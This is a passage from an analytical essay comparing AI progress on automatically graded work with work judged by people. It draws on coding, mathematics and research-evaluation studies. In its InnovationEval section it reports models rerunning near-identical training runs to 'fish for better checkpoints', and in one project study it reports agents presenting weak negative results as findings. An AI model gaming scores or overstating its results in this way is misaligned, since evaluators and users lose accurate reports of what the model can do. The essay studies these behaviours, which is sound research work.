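| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly. It also moved Cognition's own model from third to sixth of the eight models the company compared, which is some reassurance about the conflict of interest.

FrontierCode's standard can be higher than the one human contributors have to meet. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and its reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the model's work. METR's control was designed to address this difference in standards.

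Scores may also depend on whether the model is told to write mergeable code. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the company ran the model on FrontierCode 1.1 with instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it didn't optimize the instructions for the benchmark. Users could easily add such instructions themselves, so part of the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may be due to missing instructions rather than a lack of ability.

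### Professional work judged blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied human grading to work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and the rest by models. The paper mainly reports how often a model's work beat or tied with the person's.

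The best model in the 2025 GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%, which shows that models have improved quickly even when people grade the work. Some of that improvement could come from practice on similar tasks, since the 220 requests are public and OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional work. GDPval doesn't compare its human grades with unit tests, so it can't measure the error of a test-based grader.

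Newer models don't always do better. On GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of the benchmark with its own rating scale, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo formula, the newer model would win about 44% of direct comparisons. It also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45, which may explain its lower rating.

GDPval's tasks are more precise than most real requests. Each one includes all the necessary context, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on unwritten knowledge of a workplace.

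### Can people be trusted as graders?

Human graders are slow, they disagree, and good presentation can sway them. GDPval provides figures for all three problems. Each comparison took more than an hour, and GDPval collected nine per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. Grading one model therefore took about a year of full-time work.

Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If every comparison were a choice between two options, people choosing at random would agree on half. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to grade in the experts' style, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small language models judging GDPval work agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. Model judges can evidently agree with one another as often as experts do, but a shared bias could also produce that agreement.

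Random disagreement among experts mostly pulls win rates towards 50%, so a model looks closer to the experts than it is, whether it is better or worse than them. A shared preference for attractive documents is more serious because it doesn't average out. Claude Opus 4.1 came first partly because of its formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its work and inspect the layout, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points.

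Formatting is part of the job in many professions, though. A client who receives a report full of black squares has good reason to prefer another one. Good formatting becomes a problem when it distracts a grader from a mistake in the figures, and win rates alone can't show how often that happened.

Maintainers in METR's study seem to have judged patches partly on taste, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that had already been merged. But taste can't easily explain the gap between tests and maintainers. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every test-passing patch that met this 80% bar as a success, test scores were still 23.8 points higher than maintainers' scores, before any adjustment for the human baseline.

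The adjustment could overstate the models' performance, because dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones they accept by mistake.

### An error in level and an error in trend

Tests can overstate what a model can do today without overstating how fast models are improving. Suppose a model scores 30% on the tests and people accept half of its passing patches, so its score from people is 15%. A newer model scores 60% on the tests. The table shows three possibilities.

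| Share of passing patches that people accept | Score from people | Gain according to people | Gain according to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 75% | 15% → 45% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Stays at 50% | 15% → 30% | 15 points | 30 points |
| Falls from 50% to 25% | 15% → 15% | none | 30 points |

The tests overstate the older model's ability by 15 points in every row. In the first row, they still measure the gain exactly. In the second, they show twice the real gain in points but correctly show that the score doubled. In the third, none of the measured gain is real. Someone who had checked only the older model couldn't tell which row applied.

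METR's second study covers five models, enough to estimate a trend. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), which METR calls only weak evidence. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and pytest, but apparently faster for scikit-learn.

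These numbers fit the second row of the table quite well. The oldest model had 30 test-passing patches and the newest had 63, so the test score rose from about 32% to 66% in roughly 15 months. On average, the maintainers' adjusted score was 58% of the test score. If that share had stayed the same, the gap between the two scores would have widened from about 13 points to 28, or about 12 points a year, which is close to the 9.6 that METR measured. The widening gap is therefore not evidence that newer models' passing patches were less acceptable than older ones'.

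The gap might also shrink as test scores approach their ceiling, because further improvement can then show up only in the maintainers' grades. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63, and METR says the improvement was mainly in code quality. FrontierCode scores suggest that this kind of progress continued in 2026. The best score on its 100-task main set was 34.3% in June, and Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 54.6%, although Cognition revised the benchmark in between.

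### Does harder training on tests widen the gap?

None of these studies isolates the effect of training against tests. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches in METR's sample and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Two models with the same test score can therefore differ in how much that score overstates the quality of their code. The difference could come from heavier training against tests, from other training data, or from how each model responds to short instructions.

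Cognition's own model provides a closer comparison. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company gave Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning on coding, more of the same training. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for cost. The resulting model gained 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4 and 5.8 on FrontierCode 1.1. If the training had mainly taught the model to satisfy tests, its scores should have risen more on the test-graded Terminal-Bench versions than on FrontierCode. On FrontierCode 2.0, which came out after the model, it led Kimi K3 by 6.2 points.

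This is only suggestive, because points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent. Cognition also wrote FrontierCode, so it may have trained the model for the same qualities the benchmark rewards. Cognition says it repeatedly strengthened its graders during the project, which could have kept the gap from growing.

A cleaner experiment would save copies of one model at several stages of RLVR and have maintainers review the passing patches from each stage, mixed with human patches as a control, without knowing where each patch came from. If maintainers accepted a smaller share of the later patches on the same tasks, training against the tests would be the likely cause. METR needed only four maintainers to review its 296 patches, so an academic group that can train an open model could run a study of this size.

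## Progress on easily graded and hard-to-grade work compared

If automatic grading concentrates progress on work that a program can mark, released models should have improved faster at that work than at work that needs human judgement. Some of the clearest results on automatically graded work are in mathematics. Many of the best measurements of work that needs human judgement use research tasks, because evaluators want to know whether AI can take over the work of improving AI.

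### Mathematics without an answer key

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later score is for a revised version of Tier 4, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the revision is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

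Proofs of open conjectures are even better evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof came with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The model couldn't have memorized a proof because nobody had one, so exposure is zero in the earlier formula for overstatement. Grader error is also close to zero, because specialists can confirm that the formal statement of a famous conjecture expresses it correctly, which Lean can't do.

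The proof is also evidence of transfer, at least within mathematics. A model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward on a problem it never solves, so the ability to solve this one had to come largely from training on other material.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they called solving problems a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Lean can't check whether a proof explains why a theorem is true or gives mathematicians an idea they can use elsewhere. Some AI proofs probably do. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, an expert who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

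### Two kinds of work in one field

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes both easily graded and hard-to-grade work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls problems with a numeric result that anyone can check "number-go-up tasks." People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

AI agents are already good at improving measurable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

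Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For the benchmark in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were strong and consistent. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%.

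Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that when Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it. These results show no sign of improvement during months in which AI was proving famous conjectures, though there are too few pairs to show that models have become worse judges.

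The two tasks differ in feedback as well as grading. The agents in the first study could try an idea, see the resulting number and try again, while a model taking TASTE has to judge a proposal that nobody has carried out. The researchers hadn't seen the outcomes either, so their shared preferences could sometimes be wrong, and a model with better judgement would then lose points for disagreeing with them.

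### Handing over a whole research project

Other evaluators have given agents a whole project and had people judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to produce its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

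The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software had nearly all the same problems.

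Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict, because the scores were so low.

The lack of a grader can't fully explain these failures, because the agents had useful, if imperfect, feedback and used it poorly. During the project, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. None of the agents' own reviews, over dozens of rounds, recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

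InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

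On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. At similar running times, the part of the method that met the rules achieved 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score, and Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

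InnovationEval's main result is easy to grade because a program can score how well a trained model performs, but the models tested still did badly. Even newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper didn't match its result. Easy grading evidently isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. The automatic score also wasn't sufficient on its own, because people had to read the work to find out which gains were real and which ideas were new.

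Owen and Bye still describe progress as exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Their negative answer is about what AI can do now, so it doesn't settle how fast AI is improving at research.

Stewart describes a broader test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" automate that work. The same newsletter reports that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Games are scored automatically, so the contrast is what verifier's law would predict, but the office task results come from only one point in time and can't show a trend.

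### Choosing the question

Models seem weakest at deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete plans. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success.

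The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human-written paper did worst, so they probably weren't overlooked opportunities. The comparison may favour people, though, because researchers tend to publish projects that worked, whereas nobody had tried the models' proposals and removed the ones that failed.

The weakness also appears outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Study design is also hard to grade automatically, so models can evidently become good at some work that needs human judgement.

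### The same curve or a growing gap?

These results mostly show how good models are at one moment. Whether models are improving more slowly at hard-to-grade work is a separate and more disputed question.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The success rate of Anthropic's coding agent on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

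Anthropic calls a problem open-ended when it has no clear specification and the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. The result may still be easy to check. In the company's example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Finding the cause was hard, but it was easy to see whether the jobs still crashed. The mix of tasks that employees give Claude also changes over time, which can change the success rate.

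Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to research judgement. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

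The company points out that it chose moments when the person had done badly, so these figures don't show that the model has better judgement than researchers. They do suggest improvement, although each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points and the judge may favour suggestions from models in its own family.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that hard-to-grade tasks follow a lower curve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They rely partly on the study with the two rejected papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on. The reviews of those papers show a large gap in 2026 but can't show that it is growing, because nobody ran the same evaluation on earlier models.

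These descriptions could all be true of the same data. If success on gradable work follows an S-shaped curve, success on hard-to-grade work might follow the same curve two years later, or a slower one that takes twice as long to rise.

| Year | Gradable work | Identical curve, two years later | Slower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 27% |
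| 4 | 100% | 88% | 50% |

With the identical curve, the gap grows from 12 points to 76 and then shrinks back to 12. In year 2, the gap has been growing and hard-to-grade work is on a lower curve, even though both curves have the same shape. The slower curve also reaches 12% that year, so the next two years matter most for telling it apart from the identical one. A growing gap in scores is therefore weak evidence that hard-to-grade work will stay behind for long.

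### Hiding the score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a visible score. It tests how well models choose experiments in AI research, using eight tasks that each have a fixed goal, such as improving a small model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Each attempt has 40 hours on one graphics processor.

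The researchers had at least two human experts attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the expert, though the 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37.

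Normally, the model receives a validation score after each experiment. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also made a version that withheld both the score and the rule for calculating it. They told the model only that someone would score the final result.

| Model | Multiplier with score visible | Multiplier with score hidden | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
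| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Hiding the score roughly halved both multipliers, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The newer model was about 8 times as efficient as the older one with the score visible and 9.5 times as efficient with it hidden. Efficiency therefore improved at a similar rate in both conditions, as expected if progress on hard-to-grade work follows the same curve as progress on easily graded work, but later.

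The lag was also short, because frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that pace a halving equals about three months of progress. The comparison somewhat understates the models' performance, because the experts attempted only the easier version, in which the score was visible.

The models in this experiment could not see the grader, but a hidden program still scored their results. They had presumably also trained on many tasks with visible scores. The experiment therefore shows that models can carry much of their skill over to work without feedback, but it provides less evidence about work that no program can score.

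Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their tasks easy to verify. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and they don't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. But Hall and Myers summarize the finding as a doubling of AI's "ability to self-direct research", which sounds much broader. Reading an accurate score this broadly is an example of selection.

Some differences between the models' judgement and the experts' were visible only in the records of the attempts. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Models and people did not differ in originality, however. A model that classified 540 of the AI submissions found no component new to the literature in them or in the human submissions.

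### Scores that rise together

The best argument against a lasting divide is that models seem to have a general ability that affects almost everything they do. Scores on different benchmarks largely move together, and statisticians call the shared part a common factor. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way to put separate benchmarks on one scale, and its public *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this method to compare models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record of 174 in November, according to Stewart.

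TasteVal's results track this index closely. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index, and the fitted trend explains 95% of the variation between models. If research judgement depended on a separate ability that ordinary benchmarks don't measure, we would expect a weaker relationship.

But TasteVal and the tests behind the index are all gradable, so finding a common factor among them can't show whether it extends to work outside them. Most of the transfer experiments had the same limit.

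Scores on two kinds of work can also be perfectly correlated and still rise at very different rates. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 50% and 80% on coding, and 10%, 12% and 14% on legal advice. The correlation is exactly 1, so a single factor explains both sets of scores, but coding has gained 60 points and legal advice 4. The correlation shows that models that are better at coding are also better at legal advice, but not that legal advice is improving quickly.

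Two abilities can also be correlated just because both improve over time. Newer models are better at most things because they have more compute, more data and better training. The case for a broad common factor would be much stronger if, among models released in the same month, the best at coding were usually also the best at work graded by people who didn't know which model produced it.

### Progress below the threshold

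Progress on hard-to-grade work may also be faster than it looks. People often judge such work by whether they can use it, and a research paper with one fatal flaw is as unusable as a paper with ten. A model could therefore improve for years before it produces a usable result.

Suppose a job has ten parts and the result is usable only if all ten are right. If a model gets each part right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of a usable result is that probability raised to the tenth power.

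| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of a usable result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the finished jobs would notice little change as the model went from 50% to 80% on each part, then a sudden improvement as it went from 80% to 95%. Marking the parts separately would have shown steady progress throughout. For the same reason, a task can look ungradable when every attempt is so bad that a grader couldn't tell which were better.

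This could apply to the rejected papers. Kirgis and colleagues also had the reviewers mark quality, clarity, significance and originality separately. Originality got the best marks, 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other. The researchers plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with newer models. If these marks rose but the papers were still rejected, that would be evidence of hidden progress.

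The threshold argument has limits. SWE-bench is also all-or-nothing, so thresholds delay visible progress on easily graded work too. The argument also doesn't fit the TASTE results. Agreement with researchers is a percentage over 92 pairs, so a model that gradually got better at judging proposals should gradually score higher, but the newer models didn't.

Anyone can also claim that progress is hidden when none is visible. Testing that claim requires listing the parts of a job in advance and grading several generations of models on each part.

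### Other causes of uneven progress

Even if progress were proven faster on easily graded work, that wouldn't show that graders caused the difference. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that progress is fastest where both training data and evaluation measures are rich, and stalls where they are thin. The title refers to mental processes that shape what people do but leave few traces in text, such as noticing that a strategy isn't working. A model trained mostly on human text would then be weak at these processes even if graders were perfect.

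One of their examples separates the two causes. They asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, for a web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. None did it reliably. The models could build the board and the draggable pieces, but the positions were often invalid. A free software library can check a chess position almost instantly, so the models failed at something very easy to verify.

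A believer in verifier's law could reply that nobody had trained them on that task, and that doing so would be easy. This is probably right, but it means that progress depends on a company's decision to train for a task as well as on the ability to grade it.

Mineault and colleagues also collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch reports for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.2 label the mental abilities each one requires. The labels came from an existing list that sorts abilities into three levels: those AI has largely mastered, those with partial progress, and those researchers have rarely explored, such as social reasoning and lifelong learning. Almost all the benchmarks required only abilities from the first two levels. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer support.

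The survey shows how narrow the companies' published tests were in late 2025, but the list itself partly determines this result. If its top level contains abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored, then almost by definition few benchmarks will test them. The two exceptions are more informative because a program can score both, so companies could test some of the missing abilities without waiting for a way to automate human judgement.

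Task length is another possible cause. Much hard-to-grade work consists of long projects, on which small mistakes accumulate, while many benchmark tasks take a few hours at most. InnovationEval used a long project with a gradable result, and the models did badly. TASTE helps separate length from gradability because it has short tasks that only people can judge. Models do badly on those too, so neither cause alone seems to explain all the poor results.

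### The lack of a common unit

Comparing rates of progress requires measuring both kinds of work in the same unit. The results above use very different ones:

| Source | What it measures | Who or what decides | Best or latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Problems solved | Program | 97.6% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Expert's computing time divided by the model's | Program | 2.3 |
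| Owen and Bye | Share of a human paper's improvement | Program, then human reviewers | 15% |
| Baig and colleagues | Agreement with researchers' preferences | People | 60% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Conference review score | People | 1 and 2 out of 6 |

Review scores and percentages of problems solved are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Even two percentages can mean different things. Random guessing would score 50% on TASTE, where 77% is roughly human level, but almost 0% on FrontierMath.

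The apparent speed of progress in a single experiment can depend on the unit used to measure it. TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores from the same tests, on a scale where a naive attempt scores zero and the expert's result scores one, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

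Both figures can be right because learning curves flatten. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 20 hours and 84 after 40. A model that scores 84 after 20 hours is only 5% ahead of the expert's 20-hour score, but it reached 84 in half the time. Comparing the 3.0-month figure for gradable work with a score-based figure for writing or teaching could therefore suggest a large difference in speed where none exists.

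Human working time, which METR uses for its time horizons, is the most widely used unit for comparing tasks as different as a bug fix and a legal memo. It also lets evaluators express a gap between graders as a delay. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times as long when tests graded its patches as when maintainers did, a difference of 2.6 doublings. According to Anthropic, time horizons have recently doubled every four months, down from every seven. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the maintainer-graded one would trail the test-graded one by roughly a year to a year and a half, but METR's sample was too small to establish that they do.

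When progress is measured by task length, someone still has to judge whether a legal memo is good enough. Task length alone also doesn't show how reliably a model succeeds. Mineault and colleagues calculate that since GPT-4, the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time has been about a fifth of the length they complete half the time. At that ratio, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of about three hours. The 80% figure matters more for hard-to-grade work, where users can't easily discard the failures.

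The other option is to compare the model's work directly with an expert's, as GDPval does. This uses expert performance as the reference point in every field. But beating an expert half the time means more in a field where experts are far better than beginners, and experts can differ in skill from one study to the next. A comparison at equal cost would also be much more favourable to the model than one at equal computing time, because an average TasteVal attempt cost $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

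Evaluators could combine these methods by timing professionals on two sets of tasks of similar length, one that a program can grade and one that it can't, and having other professionals judge all the work without knowing who produced it. On the first set, evaluators could measure how far the program's grades differ from the professionals'. Repeating the test with models from several years would show whether the delay between progress on the two sets is constant, growing or shrinking.

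Such a test would still not cover some work. Narayanan argues that people can easily see individual researchers becoming more productive, but can recognize true scientific progress only in retrospect. Expert reviewers can judge within days whether a new study is well designed, but it may take years to find out whether its question was worth asking, and by then the models that proposed it will be long out of date.
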